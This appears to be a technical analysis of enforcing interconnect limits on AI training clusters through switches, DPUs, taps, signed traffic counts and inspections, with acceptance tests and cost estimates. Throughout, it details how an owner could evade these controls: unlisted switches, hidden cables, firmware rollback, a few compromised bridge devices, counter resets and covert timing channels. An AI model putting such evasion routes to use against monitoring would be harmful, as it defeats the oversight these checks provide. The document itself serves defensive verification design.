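| The management port | The owner's and verifier's management servers | A separate low limit |

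To apply the limit, the DPU keeps an allowance that refills by 100 KB every second and subtracts the size of each packet from it. When the allowance runs out, the DPU delays or drops packets. At 4 KB per packet, the server can send about 25 packets per second to the outside.

If the owner adds a 129th accelerator, its SuperNIC has valid hardware and a working cable but is not on the list. The other adapters do not send it their session keys, and they discard its packets. The owner can ask for a longer list, but the verifier's system would count 129 entries and would not sign it.

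Next, the owner might build a second pod of 128 and try to train one model across both. The SuperNICs in one pod reject those in the other, so the gradients have to leave through the DPUs' data ports. Even if the gateway forwarded everything, DeepSeek-R1's gradient would take almost five days to cross at 3.2 MB/s.

Connecting the SuperNICs to separate physical networks would not help either. This defeats subnet managers that each count the ports on only one network, but each DPU applies one list to all the SuperNICs in its server. The verifier must still confirm that each adapter serves only one accelerator.

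The verifier would also have to limit the management ports as tightly as the other ports and supervise large transfers such as firmware updates. Each management port runs at 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s), so a single one could carry 39 times the whole pod's outside allowance, and the 32 together could carry 4 GB/s. A tenant cannot reach the DPU's management port in zero-trust mode, but an owner who controls the software on the DPU might route data through it.

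Dividing the allowance equally among the servers causes a different problem. When one model spans the whole pod, its software may receive all the requests at one server and pass the work on internally. That server would need 2.56 MB/s, more than 25 times its share, while the other 31 would need almost nothing. If the verifier gave every server the full 3.2 MB/s to avoid this, the pod could send 102 MB/s in total, and a gradient exchange would take under four hours instead of five days.

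A better solution is for a coordinating service to assign each server a share of the allowance for a short period. It could give 2.8 MB/s to the server that receives requests and divide the remaining 400 KB/s among the others. The service would wait for a share to expire before giving it to another server. Security would then depend on the DPUs' clocks. A slow clock would let a DPU keep using a share after the service had reassigned it, and a fast one would refill the allowance too quickly. Petrie and Aarne accordingly include a reliable clock among their requirements for a guarantee processor.

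Finally, each DPU reports how many bytes its SuperNICs sent to and received from every peer. The 128 SuperNICs form 16,256 sender-recipient pairs, and each pair appears in two reports. If the DPU at one end reports sending 40 GB and the DPU at the other reports receiving 10 GB, at least one total is wrong or much of the data was lost in transit. To hide a transfer inside the pod, an owner would have to alter the reports at both ends. At 16 bytes per counter, a full set of readings takes about half a megabyte, so sending a set every minute would use less than 10 KB/s across the pod.

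The DPU should include the time, the version of the peer list and a sequence number in each report, and sign the report. The verifier can detect a missing report from the sequence numbers. It can also compare a SuperNIC's total traffic with the sum of its totals for each peer. If the total traffic is larger, the surplus must have gone to a device that was not on the list.

### Metering at the edge of the pod

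Much of this complexity comes from splitting one pod's allowance among 32 devices. In its design brief *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, Lucid Computing, which develops verification systems, instead proposes a single limiter on the connection out of each pod. The limiter adds up the pod's traffic directly, so it does not matter which server receives the requests. The company has not built the system yet.

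Lucid Computing's pod is one rack of 72 accelerators, with traffic capped at one gigabit per second (125 MB/s) in each direction, averaged over a minute. Per accelerator, this cap is about 70 times looser than the limit in the example above. Lucid Computing chose it to leave room for requests full of images, which it estimates could bring in 30 to 60 MB/s.

To compensate, the design restricts the memory in each pod and sends each request to a randomly chosen pod. An owner who split a model across pods could not direct one pod's intermediate results to the pod that needed them next. For a model with 60 trillion parameters, about ten times the size Lucid Computing assumes for today's frontier models, the data structures needed for training would fill the memory of at least 36 racks. The company estimates, using an AI research tool, that training such a model would take at least 350 times as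 much accelerator time as usual.

The design protects much less against smaller models, as the company acknowledges. Each participant in the Covenant training run downloaded about 38 gigabytes every 20 minutes. At the bandwidth cap of 125 MB/s, that download would take about five minutes, so the cap alone would hardly slow such a run.

A limiter at the edge also works only if the pod has a single way out. An owner could bypass it by running a hidden cable from a server inside the pod to one outside. A limiter in each server's DPU would still apply if the cable ran from an adapter under the DPU's control. The verifier has to weigh the difficulty of securing the pod's perimeter for one edge device against that of securing the software on many DPUs.

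### Amodo's limiter

The per-server approach has at least one working example. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo, an engineering firm, built a prototype in 2026 that uses DPUs to limit bandwidth at the compute-tray level. They regard its success, along with their own measurements, as support for interconnect limits.

The host's software cannot reach a limiter on a DPU in zero-trust mode, though it could reach the monitor in their own experiment. Sarbakysh and Moskvin give no speeds for the prototype and mention no attempts to break it, so it is evidence that a DPU can limit a tray's traffic, but not that the limit would hold if a determined owner tried to defeat it.

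In a separate test, Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* used the encryption hardware of a 400-gigabit BlueField-3 to compute a fingerprint of every packet. The speed levelled off near 162 gigabits per second because the data had to cross the DPU's memory twice. Limiting traffic takes less processing, since a meter needs only each packet's size and addresses, not its contents.

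## When the owner is the one being checked: device counts, replacement and control

A verifier who distrusts the owner has to confirm that each enforcing device is genuine and that nobody has altered it. This work grows with the number of devices, which favours enforcement in the fabric because a cluster normally has fewer switches than servers. But an owner can replace or bypass a switch more easily than an adapter.

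### Counting switches and servers

Engineers usually build large clusters from identical switches, each with k ports. In a full two-tier network, each leaf switch uses half its ports for adapters and half for links to the spine. There are k/2 spine switches, and each has one link to every leaf switch, so there can be k leaf switches. The network then connects k × k/2 = k²/2 endpoints (adapter ports) with k + k/2 = 3k/2 switches.

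A three-tier network has k groups, each with k/2 leaf switches and k/2 middle switches. Another k²/4 switches connect the groups to each other. In total, the network uses k² + k²/4 = 5k²/4 switches for k³/4 endpoints. The table assumes eight adapters per server.

| Ports per switch | Tiers | Endpoints | Leaf switches | All switches | Servers | Servers per switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2 | 2,048 | 64 | 96 | 256 | 2.7 |
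| 64 | 3 | 65,536 | 2,048 | 5,120 | 8,192 | 1.6 |
| 128 | 2 | 8,192 | 128 | 192 | 1,024 | 5.3 |
| 128 | 3 | 524,288 | 8,192 | 20,480 | 65,536 | 3.2 |

If one DPU controls all the adapters in each server, as in BlueField Astra, the cluster with 65,536 endpoints has 8,192 DPUs and 5,120 switches, or only 1.6 DPUs per switch. There are four DPUs per leaf switch, and the leaf switches could check permits for each port. Without a controlling DPU, the verifier would have to protect all 65,536 adapters, or nearly 13 per switch.

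A published parts list matches the two-tier formula. In May 2026, Cisco described a cluster of 128 servers with 1,024 NVIDIA B300 accelerators, where each accelerator has its own adapter. Each switch has 64 ports of 800 gigabits per second, which can split into 128 ports of 400. A two-tier network needs 3/k switches per endpoint, where k is the number of ports per switch, so this cluster needs 1,024 × 3/128 = 24. Cisco lists 16 leaf switches and eight spine switches, also 24 in total.

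However, Cisco recommends building two parallel copies of this network so that a single failure cannot stop the cluster, which raises the number to 48. The network for storage and outside traffic needs another 12 switches, the storage servers need four, and the management network needs 14. An owner could try to send gradients over any of these networks, so the verifier would have to protect 78 switches. The cluster also has at least 12 storage servers and eight support servers, bringing the total to 148 servers, or fewer than two per switch.

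Rack systems give the fabric a larger advantage. An August 2026 design from Cisco has 1,152 accelerators in 16 GB300 racks, with 288 compute trays. The formula gives a minimum of 27 switches, but Cisco lists 41 for a single copy of the network because each leaf switch connects 36 adapters instead of 64. There are still seven trays per switch, since each tray has only four of these adapters. Reflection's 6,144-accelerator run, described in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, also used trays with four SuperNICs. Its 1,536 trays would need at least 144 switches in a two-tier network of 128-port switches, or almost 11 trays per switch.

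### Replacing a switch or an adapter

In the protocol that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested, the owner must attest that the monitor covers every link between servers and that nobody has tampered with its readings. If traffic bypasses the enforcing device, the coverage claim is false, even if the device works perfectly.

An owner can bypass a switch fairly easily because it is a separate box with standard ports. Both of Cisco's designs let the buyer choose between a switch with Cisco's own chip and one with an NVIDIA chip, and the two switches have the same number of ports and take up the same rack space. Adapters also work with switches from other makers. Juniper's *JVD Validation Goals and Scope* lists an NVIDIA DGX H100 server with ConnectX-7 adapters among the equipment tested with Juniper's switches. An owner could buy an ordinary switch, leave it off the inventory and move some cables to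 it, and the servers would keep working.

A single 128-port switch could join 128 racks of 72 accelerators each, or 9,216 accelerators in total, using one port per rack. Each rack would have only 50 GB/s of bandwidth to the others, so a ring all-reduce of DeepSeek-R1's 1.342-terabyte gradient would take about 53 seconds. Adding that to a ten-second training step would slow training about sixfold, well short of the hundredfold slowdown Scher and Thiergart wanted.

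An owner might not need a switch. Red Hat's *InfiniBand subnet manager* notes that two InfiniBand machines can connect directly, as long as a subnet manager is running. Servers with several ports could be connected this way in a ring, which is enough for an all-reduce. A check in the switches would not detect any of that traffic.

Adapters are harder to swap in NVIDIA's current systems. Cisco describes the ConnectX-8 SuperNICs as integrated, with eight in each B300 server and four in each GB300 tray. It lists the BlueField-3 DPUs separately, with one or two in each B300 server and one in each GB300 tray.

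Buyers of other systems have more choice. Juniper tested one Supermicro server model, which uses AMD's MI300X accelerators, with either Broadcom's Thor2 adapter or AMD's Pollara. AMD has since introduced the Vulcano 800 adapter for its Helios racks. Amazon's custom adapters show that a company with enough engineers can use its own adapters even in NVL72 systems.

Integrated adapters also make a verifier's job harder, because the verifier cannot easily install its own. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests putting a monitoring device in an unused PCIe slot, and notes that NVL72 trays have eight PCIe slots for drives, some of which may be free. An owner could try to use the same slots for an extra adapter, so the verifier would have to block or inspect them.

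If the switches enforce the rule, one unlisted switch could be enough for the owner to connect 128 servers in violation of it. If the adapters enforce the rule, an unlisted switch does not help, because the adapters connected to it still block connections to unapproved partners. The owner would need to replace or compromise an adapter in each of the 128 servers.

### The owner's control of the fabric

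On InfiniBand, the owner normally runs the subnet manager and chooses its security settings. NVIDIA's guidelines recommend that the administrator enter these settings in configuration files before starting the manager.

Most of the protections against a hostile tenant do not work against the owner. Some depend on secrets the owner holds, such as the management keys, the SM_Key that identifies legitimate managers, and the key that locks the firewall against management packets. Others depend on lists the owner can edit, such as the permitted managers, the expected device on each switch port and the members of each partition. Oracle's *InfiniBand Security* warns that a fabric is "only as secure as its least secure InfiniBand host", and an owner who intends to cheat controls every host.

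The owner can also run a different subnet manager. Most InfiniBand switches contain one, according to Red Hat's *Configuring an InfiniBand subnet manager*, and Red Hat's version of Linux includes the open-source OpenSM. Red Hat describes OpenSM's features as limited and its public development as inactive, so it may not work well with the newest equipment. But NVIDIA maintains its own version based on OpenSM, and its *MLNXSM (InfiniBand Subnet Manager) Utility Release Notes* (2026) describe a release from June. An owner could run that version with different settings without writing any software.

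NVIDIA's subnet manager can already do part of what a verifier needs. NVIDIA's *Changes and New Features* lists a setting that limits the bandwidth of connected devices. If the setting allowed a low enough rate, the manager could use it to apply an interconnect limit without separate work on each switch. But whoever runs the manager could also remove the limit.

Before another machine can read or write a server's memory over InfiniBand, the adapter checks a memory key called the R_Key. NVIDIA states that this check is part of the adapter's silicon and that nobody can disable it, even with full administrator rights on the server. The check does not limit the size of a cluster, because the two machines agree on the key themselves. However, a manufacturer could make the partition check permanent in the same way.

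On Ethernet, the owner can change the switches' settings directly.

### The owner's control of the adapters

The owner has similar control over the adapters. Secure boot keeps out unsigned firmware, but the owner may be able to install an older signed version with a known flaw. Petrie and Aarne describe rollback protection, in which the device stores a version number and rejects firmware that is not newer. This protects the firmware but not settings such as the bandwidth limit or the list of permitted peers.

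A DPU's isolation from its server protects those settings from a tenant but not from the operator. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero-Trust Multi-DPU* (2026) explains how to set up a zero-trust deployment with one DPU for networking and another for monitoring. The same operator would control both, and in a governance system the operator is usually the party the verifier needs to check.

One solution is for the verifier to administer the DPUs. The owner would then be in the position of a tenant, and the existing isolation would protect the verifier's controls from the owner. On an InfiniBand cluster, the verifier could similarly run the subnet manager. Neither arrangement would require new chips, but the owner would still have physical access. The owner could bypass the subnet manager with a few cables, but would have to tamper with servers to bypass the DPUs.

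Many owners would refuse to give a verifier this much power. A DPU may be able to read an accelerator's memory, so someone who could change the DPU's software might steal the model. In Petrie and Aarne's design, a device accepts an update only if enough of the parties named in advance approve it. If the owner's approval were always required, the verifier could not secretly add a way to spy on the owner. The owner would still need other parties' approval to remove the check.

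Another approach does not rely on a device that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records traffic between a cluster and the outside world. Cankaya explains that the owner could monitor such a recorder by putting a passive splitter on its output fibre and receiving a copy of everything sent to the verifier. Cankaya estimates that taps on a data centre's outside connections would add less than 0.01% to its cost, while optical taps on its internal links would add 0.2 to 1.5%. But the owner could try to send traffic around the taps, so the verifier would have to cover every path.

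### Binding accelerators, adapters and switches

Binding means making a device work only with parts the verifier has approved. It matters most between the accelerator and the adapter. The adapter may encrypt traffic and check the list of permitted peers. If the owner could swap it for an ordinary adapter, both protections would disappear, because the accelerator would send its data to the new adapter unencrypted.

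A bound accelerator would send the adapter a random number to sign and exchange data only if the signature came from an approved device. It would also have to encrypt the connection, or the owner could let the genuine adapter sign the number and then connect another device.

NVIDIA already has some of the hardware a binding system would need. The H100's PCIe encryption is part of confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's data from the company running the server. According to Petrie and Aarne, this mode also prevents third-party devices from reading the accelerator's memory directly. A binding system would still need a way to admit approved adapters. It would also need firmware that stops the owner from turning the mode off, and only the manufacturer can sign that firmware.

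The dedicated connections in NVIDIA's BlueField Astra are a starting point for binding the DPU to the SuperNICs. For a verifier to rely on that binding, each SuperNIC would also have to stop carrying data if its DPU disappeared or failed attestation. Otherwise, the owner might remove the DPU and configure the SuperNICs another way.

Adapters could also refuse to connect to unapproved switches. The adapter would have to check the switch's identity, whereas in 802.1X the switch checks the server's. The owner must not be able to turn this check off. It matters most when the switches enforce the rule, because it would make an unapproved switch useless. But it would also prevent owners from freely mixing switches and adapters from different companies, as many do now.

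Encrypted links make this less necessary, because an unlisted switch could carry readable data only between adapters that the verifier has allowed to exchange keys. The encryption must be compulsory, and the device must implement it carefully. Petrie and Aarne warn that AES-GCM, a common encryption method, requires a new number for each message. Reusing a number with the same key could let an attacker work out the key, so the verifier would have to check what happens when an adapter restarts.

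A device that cannot encrypt everything could authenticate a random sample of its traffic instead. O'Gara and colleagues suggest occasional random challenges as a fallback for accelerators without the right hardware, but expect this to be less secure.

| Part of the system | What already exists | What is still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators that accept only approved adapters | PCIe encryption and a mode that blocks direct access by third-party devices | New firmware from the accelerator's manufacturer, and possibly new circuits |
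| Adapters that exchange data only with approved peers | Encryption hardware in many current adapters | Firmware that makes encryption compulsory and uses keys controlled by the verifier |
| Adapters that accept only approved switches | A standard way for servers to prove their identity to Ethernet switches | New adapter firmware and a protected identity in each switch |
| SHARP on encrypted traffic | Switches that add up unencrypted gradients | Switches that can decrypt gradients, add them and encrypt the result, probably with new chips |

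Binding makes repairs harder because someone has to approve each replacement part. An attacker who gained control of the approval process could add any device.

### The danger of a few compromised devices

Even with binding, a few compromised devices could still pass averaged gradients between two supposedly separate clusters, which is the bridge O'Gara and colleagues warn about.

This could make cheating much easier. If each of 10,000 accelerators checked its own licence, an owner would have to defeat 10,000 checks. Bridging two clusters of 5,000 might require only one or two devices on each side.

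A bridge can be small because an averaged gradient is the same size however many accelerators contributed to it. New hardware also makes each connection faster. ServeTheHome, a technology news site, reported from NVIDIA's 2026 presentation on BlueField-4 that a Vera Rubin tray has four 1.6-terabit-per-second links between accelerators. One such link, equivalent to 200 GB/s, could carry DeepSeek-R1's gradient in 6.7 seconds, less than the ten-second training step assumed earlier. Low-communication training would require far less bandwidth.

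Smaller pods make bridging harder because the owner must compromise at least one device in each pod. Joining 9,216 accelerators would take at least nine compromised devices if each pod held 1,024 accelerators, and at least 128 if each pod were a rack of 72.

Random inspections are a poor way to find a bridge. If 16 of 8,192 DPUs were compromised, an inspector would have to examine about 1,100 of them for a 90% chance of including at least one compromised DPU, or about 5,600 if only two were compromised. The inspector would also have to recognise the tampering.

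The verifier could reduce the number of critical devices by putting one metered link at the edge of each pod. Nine pods would then have nine links to protect, and inspectors could examine all of them. But the verifier would also need to be confident that no other connection left the pods.

### Seals, cameras and inspectors

Physical security is the main defense against these attacks. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven included on-site inspectors, six included challenge inspections, five included tamper-proof cameras, and five included limits on bandwidth or latency.

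They argue that existing ideas are technically sufficient to control accelerators in monitored facilities. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the chips, and cameras, network and power measurements, and checks on the chips would supplement their work. If the verifier still had doubts, it could require the owner to turn the hardware off, or shut down the whole facility as a last resort.

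This argument is persuasive about stopping a suspected violation, because shutting down is an option. It is weaker evidence that inspectors would detect a small bridge while the cluster was running. Koopmanschap and Barten also consider only technical feasibility, but a shutdown could be politically or commercially unacceptable.

A seal on a switch can reveal that someone has opened it, but the owner can leave the switch untouched and run a cable around it. A verifier who relies on the fabric therefore needs cameras or inspections that cover the cabling as well as the switches. Inspectors would also have to look for wireless equipment and for cables hidden inside racks.

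With adapters, the verifier can seal the accelerators and adapters in one enclosure, leaving the adapters' ports as the only approved way out. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an enclosure the size of a standard server tray or rack would be easier to deploy than one around each chip. Sensors could detect a break-in and erase the secret keys or permanently disable the accelerators.

Larger enclosures contain more parts that may fail, and opening them for repairs weakens their security. Petrie and Aarne suggest installing extra accelerators so that the system can tolerate some failures. The enclosures also have to let cooling air or liquid through, and one successful break-in would expose everything inside. Petrie and Aarne think a nation state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but the cost per device is difficult to estimate. Even a high cost per device might not deter an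 owner that needed only a few bridges.

None of these measures controls accelerators that the verifier has not found. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detecting hidden facilities would be the first part of enforcement to fail if dangerous training required less computing power. They cite an Epoch AI survey that located facilities containing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The survey looked only for large facilities and used public information, so governments could probably find more.

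### Comparing the two places

In the table, "strong" means the check should work against the opponent described, "fair" means it depends on important conditions, and "weak" means the opponent could disable or bypass it fairly easily. The hardest case has two rows because extra protections change the result.

| Case | Fabric | Adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative owner | **Strong.** There are fewer devices, and the management software already has a map of the network. | **Fair.** There are more devices to configure, and someone has to combine their reports. |
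| Honest owner with a hostile tenant | **Strong** on InfiniBand with the protections that NVIDIA recommends. **Fair** on Ethernet, where the result depends on how the owner configures the switches. | **Strong** if a DPU controls every adapter. **Weak** if the tenant can change the SuperNICs' settings. |
| Owner who intends to cheat, using equipment as sold | **Weak.** The owner controls the switches and subnet manager, and can bypass them with another switch or direct cables. | **Weak.** The owner controls the DPUs' settings and can replace some adapters. |
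| Owner who intends to cheat, with verifier-approved firmware, binding and physical security | **Fair** if adapters reject unapproved switches and inspectors can check all the cables. Otherwise **weak**. | **Fair.** Adding many servers requires tampering with many devices, but a few compromised devices could still bridge separate pods. |

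## Combining switch and adapter checks and testing the result

A verifier can use switch and adapter checks together so that each covers the other's weakness. The adapters still reject connections with unapproved partners if the owner moves cables to an unlisted switch, and the approved switches block any unlisted adapters that the owner swaps in.

### Admission and counting

A joint design could work in this order:

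1. When a server starts, each adapter, or the DPU that controls it, signs a statement of its identity, firmware, permitted peers and traffic limit. The statement travels over the management network, because an InfiniBand port cannot carry data before the subnet manager admits it.
2. The verifier's admission service compares the statement with a signed list and issues a permit for one adapter on one switch port.
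3. The switch opens the port only if the permit is valid. On InfiniBand, the subnet manager would deliver the permit and activate the port. On Ethernet, an 802.1X authentication service could do the same job.
4. The adapter and the switch each count the bytes sent and received on the link between them. Each device signs its totals and sends them to the verifier.
5. The verifier compares the two counts for every link, and checks traffic leaving the pod against the limit.
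6. If an adapter's firmware or settings change, the service cancels its permit.

Some of the software for step 4 exists. NVIDIA's *Networking Solutions* describes a telemetry service on the DPU that collects its traffic counters and a dashboard that displays them. The verifier would have to add signatures that the owner cannot forge.

Comparing the adapters' counts with the switches' counts is most useful when different companies make the two devices. If one company makes both, a single stolen signing key could let the owner falsify both counts so that they match.

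### A link with two different counts

Suppose a pod has 16 servers, each with eight accelerators and eight adapters, or 128 adapter ports in total. The cabling follows Cisco's layout, so each leaf switch serves one adapter from every server. The pod runs a permitted training job in which every adapter sends 32 GB in each ten-second step, all of it to adapters on the same leaf switch. Over five minutes, each adapter sends 960 GB.

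On 127 links, the two counts nearly match. On the last one, the adapter in server 9 reports sending 960 GB, but the leaf switch reports receiving only 736 GB. The difference is 224 GB, or 23%.

| Possible cause | Usual effect on the counts | What the verifier can check |
|---|---|---|
| Retransmission (innocent) | The adapter's count is higher, because it sends some packets twice | Error counters at both ends |
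| Reset counter (innocent, unless deliberate) | One count drops suddenly | Whether the running total fell below its previous value |
| Replaced card (innocent) | The adapter's count is lower, because the new card starts from zero | The new card's identity and the repair record |
| Faulty reporting (innocent) | One end may report zero | A second reading |
| Unlisted switch on the cable, diverting traffic (suspicious) | The adapter's count is higher | The cable itself |
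| Extra device sending through the same port (suspicious) | The switch's count is higher | The cable, and the senders' addresses |
| Altered firmware (suspicious) | Either count may be wrong | A new attestation, and counts from other devices |

Retransmission is unlikely because the adapter would have had to send almost a quarter of its packets twice, which would have slowed the job. A replaced card would have lowered the adapter's count, not the switch's.

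The verifier can then check the reports from the other adapters on the same leaf switch. The 16 adapters together should send and receive 15,360 GB. If they report receiving all of it, the missing 224 GB must have passed through the switch, so the switch's count is wrong. The job also could not have continued normally without that data. Diversion would be a better explanation if the adapter had reported 1,184 GB and the switch 960 GB, because the extra traffic could have gone to a hidden server.

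The missing amount equals seven steps of traffic. If the switch's log shows that its counter restarted 70 seconds into the period, a reset explains the gap. But an owner could reset a counter to hide traffic, so the verifier should log every reset and look for a pattern.

### Tolerances and false alarms

Counts from the two ends of a link rarely match exactly. *CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) measured the differences on two large wide-area networks over two weeks. In five-minute windows, the two byte counts differed by less than 4% for 95% of links. The two ends' reports of whether the link was working differed only 0.02% of the time. Ordinary causes of mismatched counts include packets in transit, dropped packets and clocks that are slightly out of step. The study also found a bug that a verifier could easily mistake for cheating. It made a router send some reports twice,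 with one copy falsely showing that no packets had arrived.

With 128 links and a comparison every five minutes, the verifier would make 36,864 comparisons a day. If 5% of them showed a difference of more than 4%, a 4% tolerance would trigger about 1,800 alarms a day. Links inside a cluster are much shorter and should match more closely, but the verifier would have to measure this before choosing a tolerance. The owner should not be able to choose the measurement period alone, because it could then divert traffic during that period and make the gap look normal.

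CrossCheck is a system for catching false information about a network before a central controller acts on it. To avoid false alarms, it looks for disagreement across many links and treats disagreement on only a few as a counter fault. In a four-week trial on a working network, it raised no false alarms and caught the one known error. This method would not suit a verifier looking for cheating, because a hidden bridge between two pods might affect only one or two links.

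A tolerance of 4% is also too loose. On a link carrying 960 GB every five minutes, it would allow a gap of 38 GB in that time. Each participant in the Covenant training run downloaded about that much every 20 minutes.

Comparing running totals over a longer period works better. If the two devices read their counters a second apart, one 32 GB burst could fall between the readings and create a 3% gap in a five-minute total. Over a day, the link carries about 276 terabytes, so the same timing error is about 0.01%. Diverted traffic keeps adding up, however, so a Covenant-sized download every 20 minutes would still create a gap of about 1%.

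Some gaps will still need investigation. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, warns that an owner can dismiss real cheating as a malfunction, while a verifier who treats every fault as a violation would soon wreck an agreement. The two sides should therefore agree in advance on increasingly intrusive steps that end in a finding of error or malice. For server 9, the verifier could start with the reset log, then request new attestations from both devices, then inspect the cable, and finally remove the devices for examination.

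### Cables that neither device reports

Matching counts do not prove that the verifier has counted everything. An owner could put unreported adapters in two servers, join them with a cable, and use that link to exchange gradients. Those adapters would never request admission, and their traffic would not pass through an approved switch, so the counts for every reported link could still match.

The verifier therefore needs to physically survey the inside of the servers as well as the visible cabling. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest borrowing a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check a facility's design and visit during construction to look for hidden rooms and pipes. After construction, Cankaya proposes continuously monitoring who enters the data centre, which devices they touch, and whether the servers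 emit suspicious radio or sound signals.

### Network taps as a third check

A network tap copies traffic from the cable, so it relies on neither the adapter's count nor the switch's. On optical fibre, the tap's splitter would divert perhaps 5 or 10% of the light.

Cankaya estimates that taps on the outside connections would cost less than 0.01% as much as the data centre, even with 100 times the expected traffic. At that traffic level, the parts for a site with 200,000 accelerators would cost about $885,000, compared with about $9.3 billion for the site itself.

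For the optical links between accelerators, the estimate of 0.2 to 1.5% depends on where the taps go. The low figure is based on about $25,000 of parts for a unit of 256 accelerators worth about $12 million. Every optical link leaving the unit would have a splitter, and an optical switch would connect one randomly chosen link at a time to a recorder. Tapping lower levels of the network may require new optical transceivers, which raises the cost. None of these figures includes the physical security needed to stop an owner from running cables around the taps.

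Random selection keeps the recording equipment affordable. In tests by Amodo Design, a server with a 32-core processor could fingerprint 4 KB packets at 400 gigabits per second. At one recording server per link, the example pod would need 128 recording servers to check 16 servers.

Copper links are harder to tap because a passive splitter does not work on them. Before it can copy the signal on the newest links, a tap may have to correct for a loss of 45 decibels, which leaves about one part in 30,000 of the original power. The altered switch chip discussed earlier would avoid this problem.

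Cankaya expects the links between leaf and spine switches to be the lowest practical level for taps in most clusters. In the example, a tap there could not settle the dispute over server 9, because the traffic never leaves the leaf switch. Such a tap would be more useful for checking what leaves a pod, though even that would not be enough if the pod were very large. Google's pods can hold more than 9,000 accelerators, so a whole frontier training run could take place inside one without any of its traffic crossing a tap between pods.

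### Fingerprinting traffic at the boundary

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that covers all traffic entering and leaving a data centre, but not the traffic between its accelerators. As with Cankaya's taps, the verifier receives only hashes. To check a hash, the verifier can require the owner to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which examines it without showing it to the verifier. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

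Neither side has to trust the other's processors, because the owner receives a copy of the gateway's output and can recalculate the hashes to confirm that nothing else is leaving.

An owner might also hide messages in the timing of packets or in header fields that can hold arbitrary values. The gateway would delay and resend packets to remove timing signals, and replace those values with random numbers. The owner and verifier would generate the numbers together, so neither could choose them to carry a message.

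This would make it harder to get a finished model out of the building through the monitored connections, but it would not directly stop an owner from training one. The design assumes that guards or sensors prevent any other connection.

### Where network checks fit among the six layers

Baker and colleagues divide verification into six layers, each of which could provide largely independent evidence:

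1. Security features built into AI chips
2. Network taps
3. Sensors that measure things like power use
4. Whistleblower programmes
5. Interviews with staff
6. National intelligence

Taps, switches and adapters all belong mainly to the second layer. Baker and colleagues list network cards, InfiniBand links and switches as places where a verifier could tap traffic. Adapter attestation also resembles the first layer, because it depends on security features that a manufacturer built into a chip.

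Combining all three network checks gives a verifier one strong layer rather than three independent ones, because a hidden cable or training inside a single rack could bypass all three. Other layers could still reveal the violation. For example, power meters might show that supposedly idle accelerators are under heavy load, or a technician who installed the cable might report it.

Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually build all six layers, but that an owner can probably get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress. The last three are available sooner, although their reliability depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are.

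### An acceptance test

A verifier should try to break the joint design before relying on it. The test below uses the 16-server pod, whose outside traffic is limited to 3.2 MB/s in each direction, and a second pod for the training test.

| Test | What the verifier does | Expected result | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port survey | Follows every cable, opens the servers, and unplugs each link in turn | Every port is on the signed list, and both ends report each unplugged link as down | There is an inventory error or a hidden route. The other results are unreliable until someone explains it. |
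| Unlisted server | Connects a 17th server to a free switch port, then directly to a listed server | The switch keeps the port closed, and the listed adapter refuses to exchange data | If the first connection works, the fabric is not enforcing the list. If the second works, the adapters are not. |
| Training above the limit | Trains one model across both pods | Traffic between the pods stays within 3.2 MB/s, and the verifier receives an alert | The limiter is not working, or the traffic has another way out. |
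| Permitted inference | Loads a model by the approved route and runs the owner's busiest service | Users get answers at normal speed, and there is no alert | The limit is too low, or the loading procedure does not work. |
| Card replacement | Installs an approved spare adapter, then tries the old one in another server | The spare works within an agreed time, and the old adapter stays blocked | If the spare is slow to start, repairs will be expensive. If both work, the owner can collect extra permits. |
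| Failed subnet manager | Stops the master during a training job, then tries the 17th server again | The job continues, and a standby manager keeps the server out | If the job stops, one central fault can cause an outage. If the server joins, the standby is not enforcing the rule. |

On Ethernet, the last test would stop the authentication service instead of the subnet manager.

Llama 3.1 8B, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin used in their experiment, would be a cheap choice for the training test. Its 16 GB gradient would take about 83 minutes to cross the limited link, so the slowdown would be obvious. The verifier should also try low-communication training and bursts shorter than the interval between readings. Even a working limiter would let all the traffic from Sarbakysh and Moskvin's DiLoCo run through in under nine hours, so the verifier would have to decide whether to tolerate training on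 that scale.

The inference test could fail because of how the service formats its answers. Cankaya calculates from DeepSeek's published speeds that 256 H100 accelerators could generate about 385,000 tokens per second. Many services send each token in a separate message of about 250 bytes, which at that rate adds up to 96 MB/s. A pod of 128 accelerators would need 48 MB/s, 15 times the limit. The owner could avoid this by sending compact tokens through the limited link and adding the rest of the message outside the pod.

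The verifier should repeat some tests without warning, because the owner could change the equipment after it passes. Cankaya points out that a state could practise attacks in secret on a replica of the verification system, so the verifier's list of attacks will always be incomplete.

### Costs to an honest owner

A central admission service could cause outages. Krentsel and colleagues studied five years of major outages on a large cloud provider's network and traced over a third of them to incorrect information reaching the central controller. In one case, a program did not wait for every router to respond, and the resulting map left out about a third of the network's capacity. An admission service with an incomplete list could similarly close ports that should be open. To reduce this risk, the service could leave existing ports open during a fault and require a second approval before closing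 many at once. But the first measure could let an owner delay the removal of a forbidden server by causing a fault.

Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 accelerators could earn about $100,000 a day from inference. At that rate, an outage across the 128-accelerator pod would cost about $2,000 an hour. A server waiting a day for the verifier to approve a new adapter would cost about $3,000, and the loss could be much larger if a training job had to wait for that server. Pre-approved spare adapters would avoid most of these delays.

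Passive taps can cause failures too, since some optical links have little light to spare. Cankaya expects that even a splitter taking 10% of the light would noticeably increase failures across a large fleet. Brief interruptions matter because one faulty link can disrupt a training job that spans thousands of accelerators.

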